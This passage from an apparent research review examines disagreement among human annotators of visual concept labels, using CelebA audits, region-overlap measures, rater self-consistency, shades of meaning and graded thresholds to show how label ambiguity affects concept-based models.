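The 17 disagreements over "mouth slightly open" come from a larger experiment in which Wu and colleagues had two annotators independently label all 40 CelebA attributes on 1,000 random faces. The annotators agreed on at least 95% of the faces for 12 attributes, and on 85% or less for 20. They disagreed about eyeglasses on just three faces, all of people wearing their glasses on top of the head. Most of the 14 disagreements about hats concerned scarves, visors and other head coverings. A sentence in the instructions could settle cases like these.

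Fixing the labels "high cheekbones" (512 disagreements), "pointy nose" (490), and "oval face" (466) would take more than a sentence. Wu and colleagues call these results essentially random, but they published only the number of disagreements. A lenient rater and a strict rater can disagree on 512 faces even if they rank the cheekbones in the same order.

The 95% threshold also favours rare attributes. The annotators disagreed about "bald" on 18 faces, which passes, and about "smiling" on 141, which fails. If they answered "yes" at about the rate in the labels for CelebA's duplicate photographs (3% for "bald" and 50% for "smiling"), Scott's pi would be about 0.69 for "bald" and 0.72 for "smiling".

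CelebA's duplicate photographs provided a second check on the consistency of its labels. The photographs come from the web, and the same picture sometimes appears twice with different brightness or other edits. Wu and colleagues used face-recognition software to find similar photographs of the same person, then inspected them and discarded pairs in which the face itself differed, leaving 5,068 pairs. Both copies in a pair should have the same labels, but for every attribute, some pairs had contradictory labels.

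The paper's index of inconsistency divides the share of conflicting pairs by the share expected from random labelling. For "pointy nose", 860 of 5,068 pairs conflict, or 17.0%. The label is "true" on 27.6% of these photographs, so random labels would conflict in 2 × 0.276 × 0.724, or 40.0%, of pairs. The index is therefore 0.170/0.400 = 0.425, which equals 1 minus Scott's pi. The paper describes the denominator as the share of pairs expected to *agree*, but this appears to be a slip, because its published values match only if the denominator is the share expected to disagree.

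For the third check, two people audited the labels of the 12 attributes that had reached 95% agreement. They discussed their disagreements until they agreed on an answer.

| Attribute | Disagreements between new raters, of 1,000 | Contradictory duplicates, of 5,068 | Duplicate index | "True" labels judged wrong | "False" labels judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3 | 10 | 0.022 | 3.0% | 0.4% |
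| Goatee | 16 | 79 | 0.130 | 57.4% | 1.0% |
| Bald | 18 | 25 | 0.084 | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| No beard | 34 | 119 | 0.077 | 1.2% | 39.2% |
| Smiling | 141 | 196 | 0.077 | – | – |
| Pointy nose | 490 | 860 | 0.425 | – | – |
| High cheekbones | 512 | 343 | 0.136 | – | – |

"High cheekbones" has a fairly low duplicate index, although the new raters agreed no more often than chance. The original labellers may have followed a stable rule of their own, or responded to something else in the picture, such as a smile that lifts the cheeks. One person may also have labelled both copies. Consistent labels on duplicates are therefore evidence that the labelling was stable, but not that people share the concept.

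"No beard" has the opposite problem. New raters find it easy, and its duplicates are consistent, but the audit rejected 39.2% of the "false" labels, which mark the person as having a beard. Wu and colleagues suspect that short facial hair is the cause. If the labelling company counted stubble as a beard and the auditors didn't, each group could be consistent and the two would still label many faces differently. High agreement among new raters means that good labels are possible, but researchers still have to compare the existing labels with the new ones.

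Different photographs of one person are a weaker test of agreement than duplicates. Liu and Guo (2018), in *Attributes in Multiple Facial Images*, found that CelebA's labels for features such as "pointy nose" and "oval face" change from one photograph of a celebrity to another, but some of this variation may be due to pose and lighting, which alter what a labeller can see.

### A second audit of the same labels

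*MAAD-Face* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020) also audited CelebA while building a larger set of face labels. Three evaluators judged 50 randomly chosen "true" images and 50 "false" ones for each attribute. Their answers matched 85% of CelebA's labels overall, ranging from 62% for "oval face" to 100% for "male" and "wearing hat". Readers can calculate the error rates for particular labels from the accuracy, precision and recall in the paper.

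| Original label | Judged wrong by Wu and colleagues | Judged wrong by Terhörst and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goatee: true | 57.4% | 6% |
| Wearing necklace: true | 55.8% | 20% |
| Bald: true | 43.4% | 32% |
| No beard: false | 39.2% | 18% |
| Wearing necktie: true | 30.0% | 28% |
| Mouth slightly open: false | 20.9% | 8% |

The figures from Terhörst and colleagues are rough because they are based on only 50 images per label. For "no beard", 9 wrong labels out of 50 are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 10% to 31%. But that range excludes 39%, and sampling error can't explain the gap for "goatee". The two teams must have applied different standards for what counts as a goatee, or looked at different versions of the pictures. Each error rate therefore depends on the auditors' definition as well as the labels. Terhörst and colleagues say that their results reflect the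 evaluators' subjective opinions and should serve only as indicators.

The MAAD-Face evaluators also matched 88 of the 100 labels for "high cheekbones", which is hard to reconcile with the chance-level agreement between Wu and colleagues' two annotators. An evaluator who noticed that half the images were labelled positive could have adjusted their threshold for "high" to match. Wu and colleagues' annotators may also have disagreed more than most pairs would. We can't tell from the MAAD-Face audit whether either explanation is right, because it collected just over 16,000 answers across three datasets, or about one per image. That is too few to measure how far its three evaluators agreed with each other.

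Researchers still use CelebA's labels as the standard. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined whether image generators produce some attributes more or less often than those attributes appear in the training photographs. They trained a classifier on CelebA's 40 attributes and used it to label 10,000 generated faces at a time. The classifier matched CelebA's own labels 91.7% of the time on average.

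The measured change in frequency was at least 3.25 percentage points for attributes that come in degrees, compared with 0.71 for the others. For graded attributes, many faces lie close to the classifier's boundary between "yes" and "no", so a slight shift moves many of them across it. Some of the apparent change in the generated faces may therefore come from where the classifier and its training labels placed that boundary.

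### Agreement on where the concept is

Two raters can both tick "curved beak" but outline different parts of the bird, which matters if an editing tool will repaint the outlined area. The standard measure of agreement between two regions is intersection over union (IoU), the area where they overlap divided by the total area they cover.

The same drawing error lowers IoU more for small parts than for large ones. If two raters draw 20-pixel squares offset horizontally by 5 pixels, the overlap is 15 × 20 = 300 pixels and the union is 500, so the IoU is 0.60. For 100-pixel squares, the same offset gives 9,500/10,500, or about 0.90. A lower average IoU for beaks than for wings might therefore mean only that beaks are smaller.

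Agreement on where a concept appears also needs to be separated from agreement on whether it appears. In *RipBench* (2026), a dataset of rip currents, two experts each redrew the outlines on 200 frames that the other had labelled. The median IoU was 0.81 for boxes and 0.77 for exact outlines. But every frame had already been checked to confirm that it showed a rip current, so these figures don't measure disagreement about whether one was present.

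*Assessing Data Quality of Annotations with Krippendorff Alpha* handles both questions together by treating every pixel as a yes/no rating. This brings back the prevalence problem. In a picture of 200 by 200 pixels, the two shifted 20-pixel squares agree on 99.5% of the pixels, nearly all background, but Scott's pi is about 0.75. The pixel method also doesn't distinguish separate objects, so two neighbouring birds merge into one area.

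Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2026), in *KαLOS finds Consensus*, match regions before measuring agreement. Their method pairs outlines from different raters if the distance between them, 1 − IoU, is below a threshold. Each matched group becomes one item to rate. The method records "no object" for a rater who was assigned the image but drew nothing there, and a missing value for a rater who never saw the image. It then computes Krippendorff's alpha for each image and averages the results.

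Measured agreement can depend on the threshold. The two 20-pixel squares are 0.4 apart, so they match at a threshold of 0.5 and the raters agree completely. If the threshold is 0.3, the squares count as two separate objects, each missed by one rater, and alpha for that image is −0.5. To choose the threshold, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst compare the distances between raters on the same image with those between raters on different images, and use the distance at which the two kinds are equally likely.

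Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022), in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, used the same kind of comparison to argue for replacing alpha. They tried alpha with distances on seven kinds of task, including boxes and keypoints, and found the results hard to interpret. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst consider replacing alpha an over-correction, because it already handles missing ratings and any number of raters. However, their own score rises in their simulations as more raters of the same kind are added, most steeply up to about six or eight, so a study with two raters isn't directly comparable with one with eight.

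Disagreement between raters also affects how to interpret a model's accuracy. In *Label Convergence*, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2024) took 5,000 images that two people had annotated with boxes for over a thousand types of object. They scored one person's boxes against the other's as if they were a model's predictions, using mean average precision, which rewards finding objects of the right type in the right place. Repeated samples of a tenth of the images gave scores from 62.6 to 67.5. The best model they tested scored 66.8, within that range, and they concluded that the labels now limit progress on this dataset more than the models do.

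A model can score above the estimated range, which Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst call an upper bound. Suppose two raters each give the right yes/no answer 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They agree with each other on 82% of images, but a perfect model agrees with each of them on 90%. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst accept that a model could exceed their bound by learning the habits of a dominant group of annotators. On the two smaller datasets they examined, the best models scored well below the range, so disagreement between annotators wasn't the main limit there.

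One example shows why the average overlap isn't enough to plan an edit. Two annotators boxed the same kitchen cupboard, but only one included the drawer. On a bird, raters could disagree in the same way about whether the "beak" includes the bare skin at its base. An edit confined to the smaller outline would then miss part of what the other rater labeled as the beak.

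## Telling careless labels from different meanings

The annotator who left the drawer out of the kitchen cupboard may have drawn the box carelessly, or may not think that a drawer is part of a cupboard. Either would lower the measured agreement by the same amount, but they need different remedies. If the cause is carelessness, the researcher can use better raters or collect more ratings per image, since careless mistakes tend to cancel out. If people mean different things by the word, more ratings only give a more precise estimate of how many people hold each view, so the researcher has to split the concept or narrow its definition.

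### Six raters and six shoes

Suppose six raters judge whether each of six shoes is "open". Raters 1 to 3 look for an opening at the toe, raters 4 to 6 look for one at the heel, and nobody makes a mistake.

| Shoe | Raters 1–3 | Raters 4–6 | Votes for "open" | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandal, open at both ends | open | open | 6 | open |
| Peep-toe pump | open | not open | 3 | not open |
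| Peep-toe boot | open | not open | 3 | not open |
| Backless clog | not open | open | 3 | not open |
| Slingback with a closed toe | not open | open | 3 | not open |
| Rain boot | not open | not open | 0 | not open |

If "open" requires more than half the votes, only the sandal gets that label. The label then means "open at both the toe and the heel", a rule none of the six people uses. Counting ties as "open" would make the label mean "open at the toe or the heel", which nobody uses either. A seventh rater would break all four ties in favour of their own rule.

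In most datasets, different people rate different images, so labels can look noisy even when every rater is careful. If half of all raters use each rule and five judge each shoe, one peep-toe pump will be labelled "open" and the next one won't, depending on who rated it.

A model trained on the labels in the table would learn that "open" shoes have both an open toe and an open heel. Someone who takes "open" to mean only an open toe might correct the score of a peep-toe pump to "open", and the model would use that correction as evidence that the heel is open too.

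### Asking the same person twice

In the shoe example, two raters with the same rule agree on all six shoes, and two with different rules agree on two. Average agreement over all 15 pairs is 60%, and Fleiss's kappa is 0.2. Six careless raters who all look at the toe would produce about the same figures if each gave the wrong answer 28% of the time.

To tell the two cases apart, the researcher shows everyone the same shoes again. The careless raters would repeat only 60% of their own answers, and the careful ones would repeat all of them.

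The same comparison works when raters are partly careless and partly at odds. Let p_i be the probability that rater i calls a particular image "present", and p_k the probability for rater k. If answers to repeated images are independent, then

average self-consistency of i and k − agreement between i and k = average of (p_i − p_k)² over the images

The gap between self-consistency and agreement is zero if both raters have the same probability of saying "present" on each image, however careless they are. In the example, two raters with different rules each have a self-consistency of 1, but their agreement is 0.33. The gap of 0.67 comes from the four of six shoes on which their rules conflict. Both figures must come from the same images because raters are more consistent on easy ones.

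Memory can inflate the gap between how often raters agree with themselves and how often they agree with each other, because people who remember their first answers will look more consistent than they are. A careless rater who ticks "no" on every image to finish quickly will also repeat every answer, and will look like someone with an unusual idea of the concept. Including a few images with obvious answers will catch this. A gap can also arise when raters share a meaning but set different thresholds for applying it.

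Without repeated answers, researchers can't make this comparison, so they can't tell whether Wu and colleagues' two annotators were guessing about "high cheekbones" or each following a rule.

Psychologists who study impressions of faces have met the same problem. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* examines separately whether raters are consistent with themselves and whether they agree with each other on six traits, including age and trustworthiness. It criticises reporting one agreement figure and analysing only the average rating of each face. Averages can hide a lot of disagreement. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, researchers repeatedly split people who had rated the beauty of photographs into two random halves. The halves' average ratings correlated at 0.976, but one person's ratings correlated with another's at only about 0.40. Averaging is enough to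 explain the difference, because if individuals correlate at 0.40, the averages of two groups of 60 correlate at about 0.98.

For ratings on a scale, researchers can divide V_rest, the remainder in the intraclass correlation, into two parts:

V_rest = V_raters×images + V_slips

V_raters×images reflects personal judgements, such as one person consistently finding a particular face more attractive than others do. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* explains why studies of faces need this personal part as well as the shared part, V_images. Only repeated ratings can separate the personal part from V_slips.

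The balance between shared and personal contributions to ratings depends on the property. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* found that the shared part was larger than the personal part for age and gender, and that the two were similar for attractiveness and friendliness. A large personal part can reflect differences in taste as well as in what people take a word to mean. For example, two people may both understand "attractive" as "pleasant to look at" but find different faces pleasant.

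### Counting the variants of a common word

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) compared self-consistency with agreement between people for common words, then estimated how many variants of each word's meaning exist. They recruited 1,799 people online and assigned each person one target, an animal or an American politician. Someone assigned "finch" had to say, for example, whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. There were 36 such pairs, and each appeared twice.

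When asked again, people gave the same answer 88% of the time. The paper reports that agreement between people averaged 50%, with a range from 33% to 62%, but doesn't explain how this was calculated. These can't be plain percentages of matching answers, because with two options, average agreement over all pairs of people can't fall much below 50%, even if opinion is evenly split. If the 50% is corrected for chance, plain agreement could be about 75%, which is still well below 88%.

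To find the variants, Marti and colleagues grouped the people who had judged the same target:

1. They recorded each person's first answers as a row of 36 zeros and ones.
2. They started with everyone in a single group, then took out one person at a time and reassigned them at random to an existing group or a new one.
3. They made people more likely to join larger groups. With 99 others already placed, a group of 60 had a weight of 60 and a new group had a weight of 1. Statisticians call this rule a Chinese restaurant process, after diners who choose tables.
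4. They multiplied this weight by how well the person's answers fitted the group's. The calculation allowed for slips by assuming that two members of a group would give the same answer 88% of the time, the same as the self-consistency rate.
5. They went through everyone many times, discarded the first 100 passes, and counted the groups in the rest.

With about 100 people per word, this gave 5 to 13 groups for animals and 9 to 19 for politicians. The researchers then used a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. Its basic form adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of groups found, where f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ the number with two. For ten groups, including four with one member and two with two, it gives 10 + 16/4 = 14. Marti and colleagues conclude that at least ten to thirty variants exist even for common nouns.

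That total depends heavily on groups with one member. Some of these groups may each be a person who was less careful than average, because the calculation assumes everyone slips at the same rate. The chance that two random people belong to the same group is more reliable, because it depends mostly on the large groups. It was about 14% to 70% for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians.

In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes/no questions such as "Is a finch smart?", and their answers gave similar numbers of groups. Participants were 86% self-consistent. Most people agreed that seals are slippery, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

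Both experiments used words, not images. The results show that people associate different things with the same word, but the experiments didn't measure how often those people would label an image differently. Two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still pick out the same finches from a set of photographs.

An earlier experiment was closer to concept labelling because it asked whether a word applied to a case. In *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings*, Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd (2019) asked 104 people questions such as whether a 17-year-old is an adult or a child. They tested consistency by asking again about "an individual who is almost 18". After they excluded nine people whose consistency was 70% or lower, the rest gave the same answer to both wordings 86% of the time. They estimated that each word had about five variants of meaning.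 Because they deliberately chose borderline cases, this estimate is closer to a maximum for everyday use than to an average.

In the 2023 study, participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer. They tended to guess about two thirds, whether the true share was close to zero or as high as 80%. So someone who judges shoes by the heel is unlikely to warn the researcher that others may judge them by the toe.

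### Attribute shades

In *Discovering Attribute Shades of Meaning with the Crowd*, Kovashka and Grauman (2015) developed a method for finding such groups among people who label images. They call each group's interpretation of a word a "shade". The two people who disagreed about whether patterned boots were "ornate" took part in this study.

The researchers chose 12 attributes that they expected people to interpret differently. Seven described shoes, including "open", "ornate" and "brown", and five described scenes, including "cluttered" and "rustic". Workers saw a dictionary definition but no example pictures. The definition of "open" was "having interspersed gaps, spaces, or intervals", which could apply to a shoe with an open toe or an open heel.

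Kovashka and Grauman had about 195 workers per attribute each label 50 random images from a set of 250 to 1,000. They excluded workers who answered three repeated questions inconsistently. This removed some careless workers, but three questions are too few to estimate any worker's self-consistency precisely.

If the set contains 1,000 images, two workers who each see 50 will have only 2.5 images in common on average. The researchers therefore couldn't compare workers directly. Instead, they put the answers in a table with a row for each worker and a column for each image, leaving most cells blank, and approximated every known answer as

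answer of worker i on image j ≈ A_i · I_j

A_i lists how much each of 50 hidden factors matters to worker i, and I_j lists how strongly image j shows each factor. An algorithm chooses both lists to fit the known answers, with a penalty for large values. In the shoe example, two factors would be enough. Workers who look at the toe have weights (1, 0), and workers who look at the heel have weights (0, 1). A peep-toe pump has values (1, 0), so the formula gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 for the first group and 0 for the second. The algorithm doesn't name the factors, so a researcher has to look at the images to interpret them.

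Kovashka and Grauman then grouped workers with similar weights. They chose the number of groups using the score (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is a worker's average distance from others in the same group and b is the average distance from workers in other groups. The score is close to 1 when groups are compact and far apart. They say that the method can find a single shade of meaning for a precise word, but they tried only 2 to 15 groups, so even a word that everyone understood the same way would have been split into at least two. They usually found between five and ten groups.

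For each group, they took a majority vote among its members, discarded images on which fewer than 90% agreed, and used the rest to adapt a classifier trained on everyone's votes. They then tested how well the adapted classifiers predicted individual workers' labels on new images.

| Attribute | One consensus model | Model adapted to each worker | Model for the worker's shade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 66.5% | 71.6% | 74.6% |
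| Ornate | 56.4% | 61.1% | 62.8% |
| Modern | 51.2% | 56.2% | 57.3% |
| Brown | 69.5% | 68.5% | 70.9% |
| Rustic | 66.7% | 67.0% | 67.4% |
| Average of all 12 | 64.9% | 66.8% | 68.3% |

The shade models did best on all 12 attributes, but their improvement over the consensus model ranged from 8.1 percentage points for "open" to 0.7 for "rustic". They beat the models for individual workers probably because each worker had supplied only about ten training labels, while each shade model pooled the labels of a group.

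Better predictions don't prove that the groups use different meanings, because a separate model would also beat the consensus for a group that simply says "open" more readily. The workers' written explanations are stronger evidence, because the algorithm didn't use them. For "ornate", one group tended to mention straps and buckles, and another mentioned prints and textures. One shade of meaning for "open" included shoes with an open heel, and another included sandals open at both ends. Explanations also concentrated on fewer topics within these groups than within the five to ten groups the researchers formed from the images' appearance alone.

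The classifiers used colour histograms and other hand-designed image features that neural networks have since replaced. A modern network would probably be more accurate for both the consensus and the shades, so the size of the improvement in 2015 is weak evidence about today's models. A researcher could still reuse the design of the labelling study, which doesn't depend on those features.

### Measuring disagreement without fixed groups

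Marti and colleagues' later work on words addresses two weaknesses of the shades method. Their procedure can return a single group, and it sets the expected rate of slips from repeated answers.

Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, measure how people's definitions differ without sorting people into groups. They asked 125 people for short definitions of concepts and used a language model to turn each definition into a list of numbers, so they could measure how far apart two people's definitions were. They use these distances to estimate how much two random people differ and how much of the variation comes from individuals who are consistently unusual. This method suits concepts on which people differ by degree and don't form distinct groups.

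People's own definitions of a concept only weakly predicted what they judged to fall under it. Predictions from the definitions matched their judgements 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and a ceiling of 89% set by people's own consistency. Some of the shortfall may come from the conversion to numbers. Even so, a researcher who asks raters to define "open" should also check which shoes they label as open.

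A second paper by Durstewitz, *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026), tests whether a chosen group differs from a reference population. A researcher could adapt this test to images if ornithologists are willing to correct crowdworkers' labels. The researcher would calculate the average disagreement between an ornithologist and a crowdworker, then randomly reassign who counts as an ornithologist and recalculate the average, repeating this several thousand times. If the real average is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, the two groups probably label differently. This test needs a known division between people, whereas clustering can find differences that don't follow one. Kovashka and Grauman compared their groups with the American cities where some of the workers lived and found no obvious pattern.

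### What people draw for the same word

National differences do appear in a much larger collection of drawings. In *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts*, Pera, Martino and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.6 billion sketches of 344 concepts from QuickDraw, an online game in which players had 20 seconds to draw a given word while a neural network tried to recognise it.

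The researchers limited each country to 10,000 drawings per word, which left about 223 million drawings from 100 countries. To find the main forms for each word, they used an image model to convert the drawings to numbers, reduced these to two dimensions, and looked for dense clusters. The median word had two clusters. Nearly everyone drew the same kind of donut, but people drew pizza as a slice or a whole pie, and their phones included landlines and several kinds of smartphone.

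The researchers then used odds ratios to compare how often each country's players and everyone else used each form. If 30% of one country's pizza drawings were slices and 10% of everyone else's were, the odds ratio would be (0.3/0.7) / (0.1/0.9), or about 3.9. Countries with similar preferences formed regional groups, such as South America and the English-speaking countries. Similarities between countries based on these preferences matched similarities in a survey of cultural values 32% more closely than similarities based on the words did.

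A drawing shows which example came to mind or was easy to draw, but not what else the person would give the same label. Someone who draws a slice would presumably still label a whole pie "pizza". The game recorded each drawing's strokes, duration and country, which isn't enough to tell whether the same person would draw a slice one day and a whole pie another. For interventions, the sketches matter most when choosing example images. If a researcher collects pictures of "phone" from people in one country, a concept activation vector fitted to them may mainly represent the kind of phone familiar there.

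"Fish" also split into two clusters, because some people drew it facing left and others facing right. Nobody would call these two concepts of a fish, but the comparison of countries treats this difference the same way as one between landlines and smartphones. The sample is also biased, because 41.3% of the original drawings came from the United States and the dataset kept only drawings that the network recognised.

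### Deciding whether to split

The number of clusters found depends on how the study is done as well as on the people in it. Marti and colleagues generally found more groups as they increased the sample from 10 people per word to 100. The choice of images also matters, because if the six raters had seen only the sandal and the rain boot, they would have agreed completely and their two rules would have looked like one. Pera and colleagues treated any cluster with less than 1% of the drawings as noise, so their count excluded rare forms.

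A researcher can check a possible split by grouping raters by their answers on half the images and testing whether the groups predict their answers on the other half. This rules out groups that arise by chance from a few answers, but a stable habit, such as always drawing fish facing left, would still pass the test. The researcher also needs to look at the images on which the groups differ and find a property that explains the disagreement.

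For the shoes, that would mean asking two narrower questions: "Is the toe open?" and "Is the heel open?" All six raters should answer both, including those who had ignored one end of the shoe. If agreement between raters rises to about the level of their self-consistency, the split has worked. A person can then correct the model's prediction about the toe without supplying any information about the heel. If the planned intervention concerns only toes, the researcher can instead narrow the definition to the toe. Each narrower concept will usually have fewer positive examples, so the researcher may have to label more images to train the model.

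Some differences in meaning are hard to put into words. Kovashka and Grauman found that people are good at naming examples of what they mean by a label, such as a buckle on an ornate shoe, but worse at describing everything they would include. If no wording separates the groups, a researcher can keep a label for each group and use the one that matches the person who will make the corrections. That person first has to label some images to show which group they belong to.

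Splitting the label would be a mistake if the two groups differ only in how large an opening they require. The lenient raters would then call every shoe "open" that the strict raters do, apart from labeling errors. Under the toe and heel rules, each group accepts some shoes that the other rejects.

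## Finding where a graded concept begins

Raters who disagree only about how large an opening makes a shoe "open" are judging the same graded property with different cutoffs. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, calls a concept vague if its category has no clearly defined boundary. His examples include "bald", which is also a yes/no attribute in CelebA.

### Cups, bookends and chess

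The linguist William Labov (1973) asked people to name pictures of containers that varied in width, depth, contents and whether they had a handle. People differed widely in what they called a mug, cup, bowl or vase, as Kabbach and Herbelot (2021) report in *Avoiding Conflict*.

Labov summarised the use of "cup" in a formula. To be called a cup, a round container must have a depth-to-width ratio between 1 − r and 1 + r, where r grows with each cup-like feature, such as a handle. If r is 0.2 without a handle and 0.5 with one, a container 0.6 times as deep as it is wide is a cup only if it has a handle. The boundary for one property can therefore depend on another.

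McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, looked for the same kind of boundary with words. Thirty students judged 540 pairs, such as "apple–fruit", in two separate sessions, and another 24 rated how typical each item was of its category. The students agreed both times that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't. On items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often with their own earlier answers. According to the textbook chapter *5.2 Nature of Categories*, the students changed their minds about borderline items up to 22% of the time after two weeks.

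Disagreement between people can be much larger than this inconsistency. In *The Rumsfeld Effect*, Hampton, Aina and colleagues (2012) asked 32 people the same yes/no questions about category membership twice, also two weeks apart. When asked whether chess is a sport, 58% of the answers were "no". If each person had answered "no" with a probability of 0.58 each time, independently, they would have repeated their answer 51% of the time (0.58² + 0.42²). They repeated it 83% of the time, so most of them had a fairly stable opinion about chess, but their opinions differed.

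We need a series of items in a known order to tell whether people differ in their threshold for "sport" or in what they mean by the word, because disagreement about a single item could come from either.

### A curve for each rater

For "curved beak", a researcher could render one bird eleven times, with the bill bending in equal steps from 0 (straight) to 10 and everything else unchanged. Each rater sees each picture 20 times in random order, mixed with pictures of other birds, and answers yes or no. Two raters might say "present" this many times out of 20:

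| Bend | 0–2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 0 | 2 | 10 | 18 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Rater B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 18 | 19 | 20 |

The researcher fits a logistic curve to each row:

probability of "present" at bend x = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − t)/s))

The threshold, t, is the bend at which the rater is equally likely to say yes or no. The width is 2.2 × s, the distance over which the probability of "present" rises from 25% to 75%. Rater A has a threshold of 4 and a width of about 0.9. Rater B has a threshold of 6 and a width of about 2.

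The threshold shows which pictures a rater will usually call curved, and the width shows how far from the threshold the rater's answers remain unpredictable. At a bend of 5, A says "present" 90% of the time and would give the same answer twice with a probability of 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. For B, that probability is 0.25² + 0.75², or about 63%. B may be less attentive or have a less definite idea of "curved".

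Slips on obvious pictures can make a curve look wider than it is. A rater who presses the wrong key on 5% of trials will sometimes call a straight bill curved, and fitting those answers flattens the curve. The usual remedy is to allow for a small error rate by fitting a curve that runs from, say, 0.05 to 0.95 instead of from 0 to 1. Plotting the raw answers before fitting anything also helps. If the share of "present" answers rises, falls and rises again along the series, the rater is responding to something other than bend, and a threshold would be meaningless.

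The researcher repeats the whole task on another day to compare variation within and between raters. Suppose one rater's threshold changes from 3.8 to 4.2, a second rater's from 5.9 to 6.1, and a third rater's from 5.2 to 4.8.

1. For each rater, square the difference between the two sessions and halve it. The average is 0.06, the variance within raters.
2. Take each rater's mean threshold (4, 6 and 5) and calculate the variance of those means, which is 1.
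3. Subtract half the variance within raters, because each mean still contains some of it. This leaves 0.97, the variance between raters.

The thresholds have a standard deviation of about 0.24 within raters and 0.98 between them. The 0.24 may be mostly sampling error, because with 20 answers per picture the standard error is about 0.14 for A's threshold and 0.21 for B's. Each of the three raters applies a steady rule, so showing them all the same picture of a bill that only just counts as curved should bring their thresholds closer together. If the variation within raters were larger than the variation between them, an example picture would help less, because each rater's threshold would drift away from it.

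Fitting one curve to everyone's answers loses this distinction. Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed McCloskey and Glucksberg's data and related the share of people who accepted an item to its rated typicality. He used a cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same shape as a logistic one:

z = −2.91 + 0.57 × typicality

Here z is the share of "yes" answers converted to standard deviations, so 0 means 50%. People are evenly split at a typicality of 2.91/0.57, or 5.1 on the ten-point scale. The share of "yes" answers rises from 25% to 75% as typicality increases from about 3.9 to 6.3.

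The standard deviation of this curve is 1/0.57, or 1.75 points. All of that spread could come from people judging inconsistently around the same threshold. It could also come equally from inconsistency within each person and differences between people's thresholds, each with a standard deviation of 1.24 points, because 1.24² + 1.24² is about 1.75². Hampton acknowledges that the pooled data mix these two sources.

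### The same raters with different images

Now suppose both raters are consistent. A says "present" for every bend above 4 and B for every bend above 6, so they disagree only on images with bends between 4 and 6. Their agreement depends on how many of those images the researcher includes.

| Images | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Scott's pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 10 | 80% | 0.62 | 0.60 |
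| The same, without those between 4 and 6 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Spread evenly from 3 to 7 | 50% | 0.20 | 0 |

In the first row, A says "present" for 60% of the images and B for 40%. Chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48) = 0.62. In the last row, A says "present" for 75% and B for 25%, so chance agreement is 0.375 and kappa is 0.20. By the usual bands, the same two people have "substantial", perfect or very little agreement, depending on the row.

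An agreement coefficient therefore depends on the sample of images as well as the concept. If a researcher collects pictures of "curved beak" from a search engine and adds some finches for contrast, the cases will probably be clear and kappa will be near 1. The same raters may agree much less on the photographs the model later receives. Thresholds are more useful here because they let the researcher predict agreement on a new sample. If 5% of the new photographs show a bend between 4 and 6, these two raters will agree on the other 95%.

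A graded series of faces could also have shown whether Wu and colleagues' two annotators were guessing about "high cheekbones" or applying different thresholds. Their response curves would be flat if they were guessing, but would rise steeply at different points in the series if their thresholds differed.

### A cut-off, a degree or a missing middle

The simplest fix is to state a cut-off, such as "count a bend of 5 or more", and illustrate it with a picture. This should make the thresholds more similar, but the label still covers a large range. If the training images are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the average "present" bill has a bend of 7.5 and the average "absent" bill has a bend of 2.5. A concept bottleneck model trained on these labels learns how a difference of about 5 steps relates to the class. When a person corrects the score of a bird with a bend of 5.5 from 0 to 1, the model predicts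 its class as if it were the average "present" bird, whose bill is noticeably more curved.

Image edits have the opposite problem. Bending a bill from 4.9 to 5.1 changes the correct label from "absent" to "present", although hardly anyone would notice the difference. The researcher has to state the starting and final bend, because "from absent to present" could mean almost no change or the full 10 steps.

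A graded label avoids this by recording the degree, such as the bend divided by 10. The person making the correction can then enter 0.55 for the bird above. A value of 1 now means the strongest bend on the scale, which would be wrong for most birds with curved bills. The researcher also has to train the model on graded values. The share of raters who say "present" is a poor substitute for degree. If A and B are the only raters and both are perfectly consistent, the share is 0, 0.5 or 1, and a bend of 7 gets the same value as a bend of 10.

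The researcher can also train only on clear cases, leaving out the middle band. This gives 0 and 1 a more definite meaning. With the images between 4 and 6 removed, the average "absent" bill has a bend of 2 and the average "present" bill has a bend of 8, with a gap between the two groups. But a photograph with a bend of 5 now has no correct value, and the model has learned nothing about such birds from its labels. For such a photograph, the person should leave the score unchanged or report the results for both values.

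Asking raters to pick out the middle band may not make their labels more consistent. Hampton and colleagues had 30 people choose between "definitely yes", "maybe" and "definitely no" for the same 132 items that the 32 people in the other group had judged yes or no. To compare the groups, they measured how consistently people separated "definitely yes" from the other two answers, did the same for "definitely no", and averaged the results. Consistency was 83.6% with the "maybe" option and 83.2% without it.

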